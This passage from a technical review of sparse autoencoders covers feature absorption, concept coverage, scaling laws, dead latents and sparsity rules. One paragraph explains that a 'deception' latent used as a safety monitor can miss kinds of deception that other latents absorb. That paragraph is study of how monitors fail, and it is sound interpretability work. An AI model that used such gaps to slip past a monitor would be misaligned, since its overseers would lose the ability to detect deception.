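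Other proposals change the training data or procedure. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the co-occurrence patterns in the text that absorption depends on, and reports less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* repeatedly trains a dictionary, keeps the encoder directions of the general latents that matter most for predicting the next token, and retrains the rest. Finding the lasting core of 197 latents for Gemma 2 2B took seven training runs, but dictionaries built around it improved on several SAEBench scores.

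### Using one latent as a detector

Chanin et al., Karvonen et al. and Jin et al. all tested for absorption in open models, so they didn't measure rates for the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. Outsiders can't run the tests without access to those models' activations. The widest of these dictionaries, with 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for GPT-4, are far beyond the range in which anyone has measured how absorption changes with width. Their general latents could have many gaps if absorption keeps growing with width, or fewer if very wide dictionaries recover parent features as well as child features.

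The uncertainty matters most for safety monitoring. Suppose a company uses a general "deception" latent to flag suspicious outputs. If one common kind of deception has its own latent, the general latent may not fire on it, and the general latent's top examples would not show the gap. Even if a strong activation were good evidence of deception, the lack of one would be only weak evidence that an output is honest.

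Absorption also affects interventions. When Chanin and colleagues turned off the latent for a word's first letter and turned on the latent for another, the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Adding the absorbing latents to a detector or an intervention would help, but finding them requires labelled examples of the property. One can also use those examples to train a linear probe on the activations. In the first-letter tests, the probes classified words better than the best single latents from any dictionary tested.

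## Dictionary size and which concepts get a latent

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues expected a dictionary that was too small to "fail gracefully", covering the model's features at a coarser resolution. They thought there might be no correct number of features, and that if there was one, getting it slightly wrong would do little harm. They worried more about the practical side of scale, because nobody knew how the best ratio of latents to neurons, or the amount of training data, would change as language models grew. They hoped for scaling laws, formulas that relate the result of training to the resources used.

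The stitching experiments showed that a small dictionary can miss a topic altogether. The Sonnet study added a rule of thumb for which concepts go missing. The scaling laws come from the Sonnet and GPT-4 studies.

### Coverage and frequency

Templeton and colleagues checked whether Sonnet's dictionaries had a latent for each member of a family of concepts, such as physicists or London boroughs. The test had three steps:

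1. They gave Sonnet a prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active latents and had Sonnet write a description of what each one fires on.
3. A human rater read the descriptions and judged whether any of them named the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent detects.

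The rater was fairly strict. A description that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, while one that said "especially" Feynman barely counted.

Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the widest had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs. Sonnet itself can list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them.

To find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent, the researchers chose 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They picked single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The counts are imperfect, since a search for "lead" also finds the verb. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of getting a latent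 was similar in all four categories, slightly below one divided by the number of living latents (those that still fire).

| Dictionary | Living latents | One divided by living latents |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| About 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| About 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

In the widest dictionary, a concept therefore needs roughly one mention in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent. The chance rises gradually around that frequency. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of living latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The widest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest, but because a larger share of its latents are dead, it reaches concepts only about 11 times as rare.

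By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If 65% of the latents died, as in the widest Sonnet dictionary, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion latents in total.

A frequency threshold is expected if each feature is either present or absent and one latent is enough to represent it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) point out that leaving out a feature adds an error of 1 to the loss each time the feature occurs, while representing it adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. A latent for a feature with frequency $p$ therefore lowers the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, so $N$ latents lower the loss most by covering the $N$ most common features. Templeton and colleagues suggest a link to Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common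 item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. Under that law, a dictionary with ten times as many living latents should have latents for concepts ten times as rare.

The test can't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text from that of its frequency in Sonnet's, because the two texts were very similar. If frequency in the dictionary's text is what matters, researchers could get latents for rare concepts with less compute by training the dictionary on text that mentions them often. This would help less if Sonnet itself represents rare concepts less distinctly.

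### A missing latent and missing information

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because several broader latents can identify it together. Templeton and colleagues give an example in which a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State together specify New York City. The coverage test would count New York City as missing from such a dictionary.

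This makes the borough result harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues take it as a sign that Sonnet contains many more features than they found. That is plausible, but Sonnet might also represent some boroughs only as combinations of other features. A wider dictionary would then add latents for those boroughs that match no feature in the model. The test also covers only five latents on one token, so it could miss a borough latent that fires weakly or on a different word. In GPT-2 small, stitching showed that some latents of a wider dictionary carry information that the narrower one lacks, but nobody has published a stitching test for Sonnet.

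A researcher who searches a dictionary by hand for a latent about a rare poison and finds none can't conclude that the model lacks information about the poison, or even that the dictionary has lost that information.

### Scaling laws for the error

Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a rough measure of a dictionary's quality, since dictionaries with low loss tended to have more interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so a fixed amount of compute allows a wide dictionary with little training or a narrow one with more. The researchers tried many combinations and found that, with the best split for each amount of compute, the loss fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of compute lowered it by about the same percentage. The best width and number of steps also followed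 power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. They used this analysis to decide how long to train the dictionary of 34 million latents.

Gao and colleagues found a similar power law for GPT-4, but they doubted that it was the right target. People train a language model for its predictions, whereas they train a dictionary for its latents and have little use for the reconstruction itself. A wider dictionary also has an easier task, since it has more directions to choose from. They therefore trained a second series of dictionaries until the error stopped improving, and fitted a formula for the final error $L$ with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token:

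$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

An error of 0.25 means that the dictionary explains 75% of the variance. Widening the dictionary shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends only on $k$.

For 128 active latents, $\ln k$ is 4.85, and for $2^{20}$ latents (about 1 million), $\ln n$ is 13.86. The exponent of the first term is then

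$$-0.50 + 1.26 - 0.24 - 2.83 \approx -2.30$$

and the term itself is about 0.10. The second term is $e^{-1.73}$, or about 0.18, which brings the error to 0.28. The table repeats the calculation for $2^{24}$ latents (about 17 million, the width of the GPT-4 dictionary) and for 32 active latents.

| Active latents | Error at $2^{20}$ latents | Error at $2^{24}$ latents | Part that does not shrink with width |
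|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

With 128 active latents, making the dictionary 16 times as wide lowers the error by only a sixth, and the fixed part makes up about three quarters of the remaining error. For the smaller dictionary with 32 active latents, quadrupling the number of active latents helps more than making the dictionary 16 times as wide. However, the formula holds only when $k$ is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

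Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant term, but including one improved the fit substantially. This term may come from noise or other structure in the activations that sparse directions capture poorly.

Reconstruction error is a poor measure of coverage. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens can add very little to the average error, so a dictionary could gain or lose latents for thousands of such concepts with hardly any change in variance explained. Someone who cares about rare concepts, such as a particular chemical weapon, needs a coverage test as well as a reconstruction score.

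### Larger models and other layers

Bricken and colleagues asked how a dictionary's width should change as the language model grows. Gao and colleagues compared dictionaries with 32 active latents across models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased. A width that works well for a small model is therefore likely to be too small for a large one.

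The GPT-4 formula describes a single late layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version without the fixed term to each layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 public dictionaries with up to about 1 million latents. They compared the width exponent, which measures how quickly the error falls as the dictionary widens. For GPT-4 with 50 active latents, the exponent is 0.181, so doubling the width removes about 12% of the error that can shrink. In Gemma, the exponent was high near the input, dropped in the middle layers, and rose to a peak close to the depth OpenAI had chosen, where it was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value.

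Anthropic trained its dictionaries on activations from the middle of Sonnet. If Sonnet resembles Gemma in this respect, extra width reduces the error there more slowly than the GPT-4 formula suggests. The Gemma evidence is limited, though, because most layers had dictionaries of only two widths and Google had trained the wider ones on more data, so the exponents reflect the amount of training data as well as width.

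### Features with more than one dimension

The argument that a dictionary learns features in order of frequency assumes that one latent is enough for each feature. Bricken and colleagues already suspected that some features might need more than one because they are manifolds, which are continuous shapes such as circles or curved surfaces. They suggested that this could be why latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow.

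To work out how manifolds would affect scaling, Michaud and colleagues first trained small dictionaries on points from a circle. With more latents, each latent covered a shorter arc and fired less often, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle. A large dictionary might similarly use latents to cover a common manifold more finely and leave rarer features without any.

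Suppose a manifold is active on a tenth of all tokens and its loss with $n$ latents is $n^{-0.05}$, a very slow decline. Once it has 1,000 latents, one more lowers the average loss by about

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 1000^{-1.05} \approx 0.0000035$$

If we ignore the sparsity penalty, a latent for a simple on-off feature with frequency $p$ lowers the loss by $p$. Training would therefore allocate a 1,001st latent to the manifold rather than a first latent to any feature that occurs less than about once in 280,000 tokens.

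The general result depends on two exponents. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as

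$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. A single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple on-off features, and a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

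Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real dictionaries. Their best argument against it comes from more realistic toy data. In the circle data, every point was the same distance from the centre. When they let the distance vary, as it would if a feature can be more or less intense, the dictionaries stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. They also found few latents with nearly identical directions in the public Gemma 2 dictionaries they examined, and there should be many such latents if they were covering the same small manifold.

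Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They sorted the latents of two Gemma dictionaries by how often they fire, and found that frequency falls as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. From this they infer that $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the power in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and the harmful case impossible. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of features, for example because of absorption.

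Other results suggest that manifolds do take up some extra latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B used more latents for calendar years than the property has dimensions. Zaher and colleagues found that width helped least in the Gemma layers with the most curved activations. Because curvature and dimension vary together in Gemma, they also trained dictionaries on 150 artificial manifolds where the two varied independently. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the reconstruction error fell with width, while curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest width. These results show that manifolds make reconstruction harder, but they don't measure how many rare features a dictionary loses as a result.

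### Training data for wide dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if learning a feature takes a fixed number of examples, training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop improving grew as width to the power 0.65, so a dictionary 16 times as wide needed about six times as many tokens. They noted that this trend can't continue indefinitely. With a fixed number of active latents per token, the average latent would be active on about a fifth fewer training tokens with each doubling of width, and eventually on almost none.

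Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, separated the total amount of training from the number of different activation vectors, since a dictionary can be trained on the same vector more than once. They trained dictionaries with 32 active latents on Llama 3.1 8B and looked for the smallest set of vectors that brought variance explained to within half a percentage point of the best result.

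| Width | Different activation vectors needed |
|---|---|
| About 16,000 | 20 million |
| About 32,000 | 40 million |
| About 64,000 | 80 million |
| About 128,000 | 160 million |

The number of vectors needed doubles when the width doubles, as Templeton and colleagues assumed, and is about 1,200 per latent. At that rate, a dictionary of 34 million latents would need about 40 billion vectors, and one of a billion would need more than a trillion. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the four widths tested, and the tested set sizes were a factor of two apart. The fitted formula also has a ceiling of 76% on variance explained, and the best dictionary reached 72%.

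Training repeatedly on the same data helps only with features that appear in it. If a feature appears on one token in 12 million, a random sample of 12 million tokens has about a 37% chance of missing it, and if it does, more passes over the sample won't produce a latent for that feature. Missing such a rare feature barely changes variance explained, so the amounts in the table are probably too low for anyone who wants good coverage.

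A dictionary can also reconstruct well before its latents have settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data. Those trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions only modestly worse than those trained on 500 million. But in one of their designs, only 2% of the latents from the 5-million-token run closely matched a latent from the 500-million-token run. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

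### The cost of finding every feature

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues thought training a dictionary could plausibly take more compute than training the language model. They imagined an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and 100 latents per neuron. The encoder and decoder would each have 10,000 × 1 million weights, or 20 billion parameters in total. Learning rare features might also require a large part of the language model's training text.

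Experience with Sonnet strengthened that expectation. Templeton and colleagues did not know how many features Sonnet has, or how to tell whether a dictionary had found them all, but they thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model took, which they considered untenable.

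The frequency rule allows a rough estimate of the compute needed to go from 12 million living latents to a billion in a single layer, an increase of about 83 times. If data must grow in proportion to width, compute grows with the square of the width, by a factor of about 7,000. If data grows at the slower rate that Gao and colleagues measured, the factor is about 1,500. Both figures assume that the share of dead latents stays the same, and neither includes other layers or features rarer than one in a billion tokens.

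Templeton and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce the compute needed: training each latent with less compute, for instance with a mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network on each input, and learning rare features from fewer examples. Reusing data, as Koriagin and colleagues did, saves some compute because the language model has to produce fewer activations, but the dictionary still needs as many training steps. At the largest training budget, their smallest sets took up between an eighth and a sixty-fourth of the usual storage.

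Recent releases for open models have mostly added layers and models instead of widening individual dictionaries. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released dictionaries for three Qwen3 models. Each dictionary for the 1.7-billion-parameter model has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, so the total reaches millions only across many layers and positions. On attention outputs, the wider dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently than narrower ones with the same number of active latents. He and colleagues suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes. The widest Gemma dictionaries have about 1 million latents, the same as the smallest of the three Sonnet dictionaries. If the Sonnet rule holds for Gemma, which nobody has checked, these dictionaries would cover few concepts that appear less than once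 in a million tokens, even with no dead latents.

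## Dead latents

About 22 million of the 34 million latents in the widest Sonnet dictionary never fired when Templeton and colleagues ran it on a sample of 10 million tokens. Such latents, which researchers call dead, use computing power in training but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. The dictionary may have more latents than the language model has features, or training may not have made use of latents that could have represented something.

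### Dead, rare and ultra-low-density latents

The number of dead latents depends on how much text the researchers check. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. The table applies this formula to three cut-offs. The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, used 2 million tokens. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. used 10 million, and Bricken et al. used about 102 million activation vectors.

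| The latent fires on | Silent for 2 million | Silent for 10 million | Silent for 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1 million | 14% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 token in 10 million | 82% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 token in 100 million | 98% | 90% | 36% |

A very rare latent can therefore look dead. The frequency threshold for the widest Sonnet dictionary is about one mention in 12 million tokens. At that rate, a latent that fired once per mention would have a 43% chance of never firing in the sample. A larger sample would probably lower the share of Sonnet latents that appear dead somewhat.

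A latent that fires occasionally may still be useless. Bricken and colleagues plotted how often their latents fired and found that in many dictionaries they formed two clusters, one firing on about 1 token in 100,000 and the other on about 1 in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the first cluster were interpretable, but almost none were in the second, which they named the ultralow density cluster. With longer training, more of the latents in the second cluster stopped firing completely.

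The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* proposes an explanation for the ultra-low-density latents. Neel Nanda, who replicated the one-layer study, had noticed that their encoder directions were nearly identical, while their decoder directions looked random. According to Anthropic, these latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so their firing only increased the loss, and training kept pushing their activations down. The one-layer autoencoder subtracts a bias from its input, which gives the model's least active neurons a constant nonzero value. Weights on those neurons can therefore act as an extra negative bias, and all the failing latents developed such weights. On this account, ultra-low-density latents are nearly dead and do not represent rare features. Gao and colleagues did not see a second cluster in their dictionaries.

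### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. Let $s_i$ be latent $i$'s encoder sum and $f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_i)$ its activation. For its encoder row $w_i$ and decoder column $d_i$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i > 0]\,(x - b_d), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial d_i}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 = -2 f_i\,(x - \hat{x})$$

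where $\mathbf{1}[s_i > 0]$ is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. When the sum is negative, both gradients are zero. If it is negative on every input, training no longer changes the latent, however large the reconstruction error is. Only an indirect change, such as a shift in the bias $b_d$ that all latents share, could bring it back.

A single update can kill a latent. Suppose a latent's highest pre-activation on any input is 0.3, and an update lowers its encoder bias by 0.4. Its highest pre-activation is now −0.1, so the latent is off on every input and no later gradient will raise the bias. A high learning rate makes such updates more likely. Bricken and colleagues also linked dead latents to small batches, repetitive data and very long training.

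Dictionaries that use TopK, a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token, have a similar problem. A latent with a positive sum may still never be among the top $k$, and then it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error.

### Resetting latents and ghost gradients

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling, which means resetting them to represent inputs that the dictionary reconstructs badly. They did this four times, at 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps of a run of 1 million steps:

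1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to its squared loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn.
4. Scale the input to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Point the encoder row the same way, with a fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set its bias to zero.
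6. Clear the optimiser's stored information about the weights that have changed.

The short encoder row makes the new latent fire weakly at first, so it disturbs the others less. Resampling worked better than doing nothing or giving dead latents random new weights. However, the loss still jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge.

Resampling also became less adequate as dictionaries grew. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that more than half the latents in very large dictionaries could easily be dead even with resampling. Its proposed replacement, ghost grads, runs the dead latents in a separate pass and trains them to predict the error that the live ones leave. This pass uses an exponential function instead of ReLU, so that even a latent with a negative sum has a gradient. Ghost grads left few or no dead latents but roughly doubled the computation. A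 month later Anthropic wrote that the method had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in first tests on larger ones.

Anthropic had stopped using both methods by the April 2024 issue of its *Circuits Updates*. Its new recipe started each encoder row in the same direction as the matching decoder column and raised the L1 penalty gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and the recipe had worked without trouble for dictionaries with several million latents.

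### The losses in Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues used this recipe for Sonnet, where it did not prevent heavy losses.

| Width | Dead share | Dead latents | Living latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 0.02 million | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 1.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 21.8 million | 11.7 million |

The number of living latents grew only about elevenfold while width grew 32-fold. Going from 1 million to 4 million latents added 54 living latents for every 100 new ones, but going from 4 million to 34 million added only 31 per 100. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents.

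### OpenAI's two remedies

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, only 7% were dead. They attribute most of the improvement to two measures.

The first is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the direction it writes, as in Anthropic's recipe. The two sets of weights can then drift apart during training. A short calculation suggests why this helps. Adding a latent with activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$ of length 1 to an empty reconstruction changes the squared error by

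$$\lVert x - f d\rVert^2 - \lVert x\rVert^2 = -2f\,(x \cdot d) + f^2$$

If the encoder row is also $d$ and the biases are zero, $f$ equals $x \cdot d$ whenever the latent fires, and the change is $-f^2$, so the latent is useful from the start. If the encoder row is an unrelated random direction, $x \cdot d$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average change is $+f^2$. Training then tends to push the activation down before the latent becomes useful.

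The second measure is an auxiliary loss. During training, Gao and colleagues flag a latent as dead once it has been silent for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. On each input, they take the flagged latents with the largest encoder sums, usually 512 of them, and use these to predict the error $e$ that the main reconstruction leaves:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_d z, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert e\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2$$

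Here $z$ contains the activations of the selected dead latents and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the remaining error is (0, 1), and a single dead latent has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 0.5. Its prediction is (0.3, 0.4), which leaves (−0.3, 0.6). The gradient increases the latent's activation and turns its decoder direction towards (0, 1). The latent learns to represent something that the living latents miss, and its activation may eventually be large enough to be among the top $k$. The method resembles ghost grads, but it adds only about 10% to the computation because the dead latents' encoder sums are already available.

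In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, up to 90% were dead without these measures. With either or both, the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early spike. The GPT-4 dictionary had about 15.6 million living latents, a third more than the widest Sonnet dictionary, though it was half as wide. Anthropic also initialized its encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so the auxiliary loss is a likely reason for the difference. But the two dictionaries also differ in language model, layer, amount of training and sparsity rule, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

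Anthropic later adopted other ways of giving silent latents a gradient. The January 2025 issue of its *Circuits Updates* describes a very small penalty on latents that do not fire, which pushes their encoder sums up towards the threshold for firing. Anthropic also sets the starting biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. In a dictionary of 10 million, each latent would start out firing on about 0.1% of inputs.

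### Scoring latents by direction

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trace many dead latents to the way the encoder scores its input. The usual score is

$$w_i \cdot x = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\,\cos(x, w_i)$$

so it depends on the length of the encoder row and the length of the activation vector as well as the angle between them. Many language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes most of the information in the vector's length. Naihin and Stambler fix the length of every encoder row at 1 and replace $\lVert x\rVert$ with $\lVert x\rVert^a$, where training chooses $a$. At $a = 1$ the vector's length counts in full, and at $a = 0$ only direction matters. When all latents shared one value of $a$, training settled on about 0.26 or less in the three layers tested.

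They compared this cosine scoring with the usual scoring at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, an open model, using 50 million tokens. The counts of living latents in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Scoring | Width | Active per token | Dead share | Living latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | About 16,000 | 80 | 77.4% | 3,700 |
| Usual | About 49,000 | 80 | 89.4% | 5,200 |
| Usual | About 49,000 | 240 | 31.2% | 33,800 |
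| Cosine | About 16,000 | 80 | 28.2% | 11,800 |

Tripling the width raised the share of dead latents but still added about 1,500 live ones. Changing the score added about 8,000 without extra width. Naihin and Stambler conclude that the score, rather than a lack of capacity, causes the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because allowing three times as many active latents also prevented most of the deaths (third row).

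These dead shares match the paper's runs without an auxiliary loss. With that loss, almost no latents were dead under either score in the paper's main experiments, which shared one budget of active latents across a batch of tokens. When each token instead had its own budget of 80, 91.7% of latents at layer 18 died under the usual score despite the auxiliary loss, compared with 6.1% under cosine scoring.

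The proposed cause is that a few latents with long encoder rows score high on most tokens and fill the available places, so the others receive no training. For example, a row of length 4 with a cosine of 0.3 to the input scores 1.2 times the input's length, while a better-aligned row of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores only 0.9 times. Fixing all row lengths at 1 tests this explanation. It cut the share of dead latents from 92.4% to zero under a rule that selects activations by absolute size, but only from 91.7% to 80.5% under ordinary TopK, so row length explains some of the deaths but not all.

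TopK with an auxiliary loss did surprisingly badly here after doing so well on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues scaled every input to length 1 and trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 50 million, and either difference may have helped.

### Exhausted features or failed training

The 2023 view that dead latents are mainly a product of training has held up well. The clearest evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, on which Naihin and Stambler trained dictionaries of only 9,216 latents without an auxiliary loss. Between 54% and 69% of the latents were dead with the usual score, but at most 0.1% were dead with cosine scoring. If latents died because the model had run out of features, changing the training method would not revive so many of them. Similarly, Sonnet's dictionary had 22 million dead latents even though it lacked latents for about 40% of the London boroughs.

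A low dead count is weak evidence that a dictionary is good. When Naihin and Stambler revived all the dead latents by fixing the row lengths, the average accuracy of the best single latent on eight classification datasets fell from 69.0% to 66.8%. A dictionary with cosine scoring reached 82.7%, even though 6.2% of its latents were dead. Splitting a feature into several latents also lowers the training loss, so a revived latent may only divide up something the dictionary already represents. The larger number of living latents in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary therefore doesn't show that OpenAI found more features than Anthropic did.

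The auxiliary loss may even make the rarest features harder to learn. A latent that correctly detects a feature occurring once in 50 million tokens will usually be inactive long enough for the training code to flag it as dead. The auxiliary loss then trains it to reduce unrelated errors. Gao and colleagues note that the minimum activation rate for their latents is, in a sense, one in 10 million tokens, although the small weight on the auxiliary loss may allow lower rates.

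## How sparsity is enforced: L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The one-layer study and the Sonnet study used an L1 penalty to keep their dictionaries sparse. In 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI replaced the penalty with rules that select or count the active latents directly. One of their main objections to L1 was that it makes activations too small, which is known as shrinkage.

### What the L1 penalty distorts

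A single latent is enough to show shrinkage. Suppose its decoder direction has length 1 and the input is $x$ times that direction. If the latent's activation is $f$, the loss is

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The derivative, $-2(x-f) + \lambda$, is zero at $f = x - \lambda/2$. With $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest at an activation of 0.9. An activation of 1 would reconstruct the input exactly, but its loss is 0.20, compared with 0.19 at 0.9. One latent is active in both cases, so the lower activation adds reconstruction error without making the dictionary sparser.

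The penalty used for Sonnet, which multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column, still causes shrinkage because it reduces the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5, after scaling the activation vectors so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. On that scale, a latent at right angles to all the other active ones would contribute 2.5 too little. A contribution of 25 would shrink by a tenth, one of 5 would shrink by half, and any below 2.5 would fall to zero.

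The underlying problem is that L1 penalizes the size of activations rather than the number of active latents. It penalizes an activation of 10 a hundred times as much as one of 0.1, although each is one active latent. Researchers used L1 anyway because a count provides no gradient for training. Lowering an activation from 3.0 to 2.9, for example, leaves the count unchanged.

ReLU makes this worse because a latent's encoder sum is often slightly positive when its feature is absent, and ReLU keeps these small values. Lowering the encoder bias enough to remove them also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount.

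### Gated encoders

The newer rules determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. The table shows them applied to the encoder sums of four latents on two tokens.

| Rule | Token A: 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 | Token B: 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.4 | 2.6, 1.6, 1.1, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gated, gate bias −0.5 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
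| TopK, $k = 2$ | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 2$ | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0 | 1.0, 0.3, 0, 0 |

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder into a gate and a magnitude:

$$f = \mathbf{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

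The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The two matrices share their directions and differ only in scale, so the gate adds few parameters. In the table, the first latent's sum on token B is 1.0. Its gate value is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is positive, so the latent is active at its full strength of 1.0. The L1 penalty applies to the gate value of 0.5 and doesn't shrink the output. Because the on-off step has no useful gradient, the positive gate values must also reconstruct the input by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder. This adds about 50% to the compute for each training step.

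To measure shrinkage, the researchers calculated how much they would have to rescale each dictionary's reconstructions to minimise the error. In a one-layer model and in Pythia-2.8B, standard dictionaries produced reconstructions that were too small, while gated ones needed almost no correction. In many parts of the models tested, gated dictionaries needed half as many active latents to preserve the model's predictions equally well. The standard dictionaries in this comparison had 50% more latents, to equalise the computation.

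Shrinkage explains only a small part of that gain. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard dictionary's directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent, shrinkage disappeared, but most of the gap with gated dictionaries remained. The L1 penalty had apparently also made the directions worse. They concede that pruning weak activations from a standard dictionary might be an easy way to close some of the gap. In a blinded study, human raters found the gated latents slightly more interpretable than the standard ones, but the difference was inconclusive.

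### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest sums on each token, and the main loss is just the squared error:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

One way to test for shrinkage is to keep each token's set of active latents, freeze the decoder and search for activations that reconstruct the input better. The improved activations were larger on average than the originals for ReLU dictionaries, but showed no such bias for TopK dictionaries. As in the gated study, correcting the activations closed only part of the gap between the two designs.

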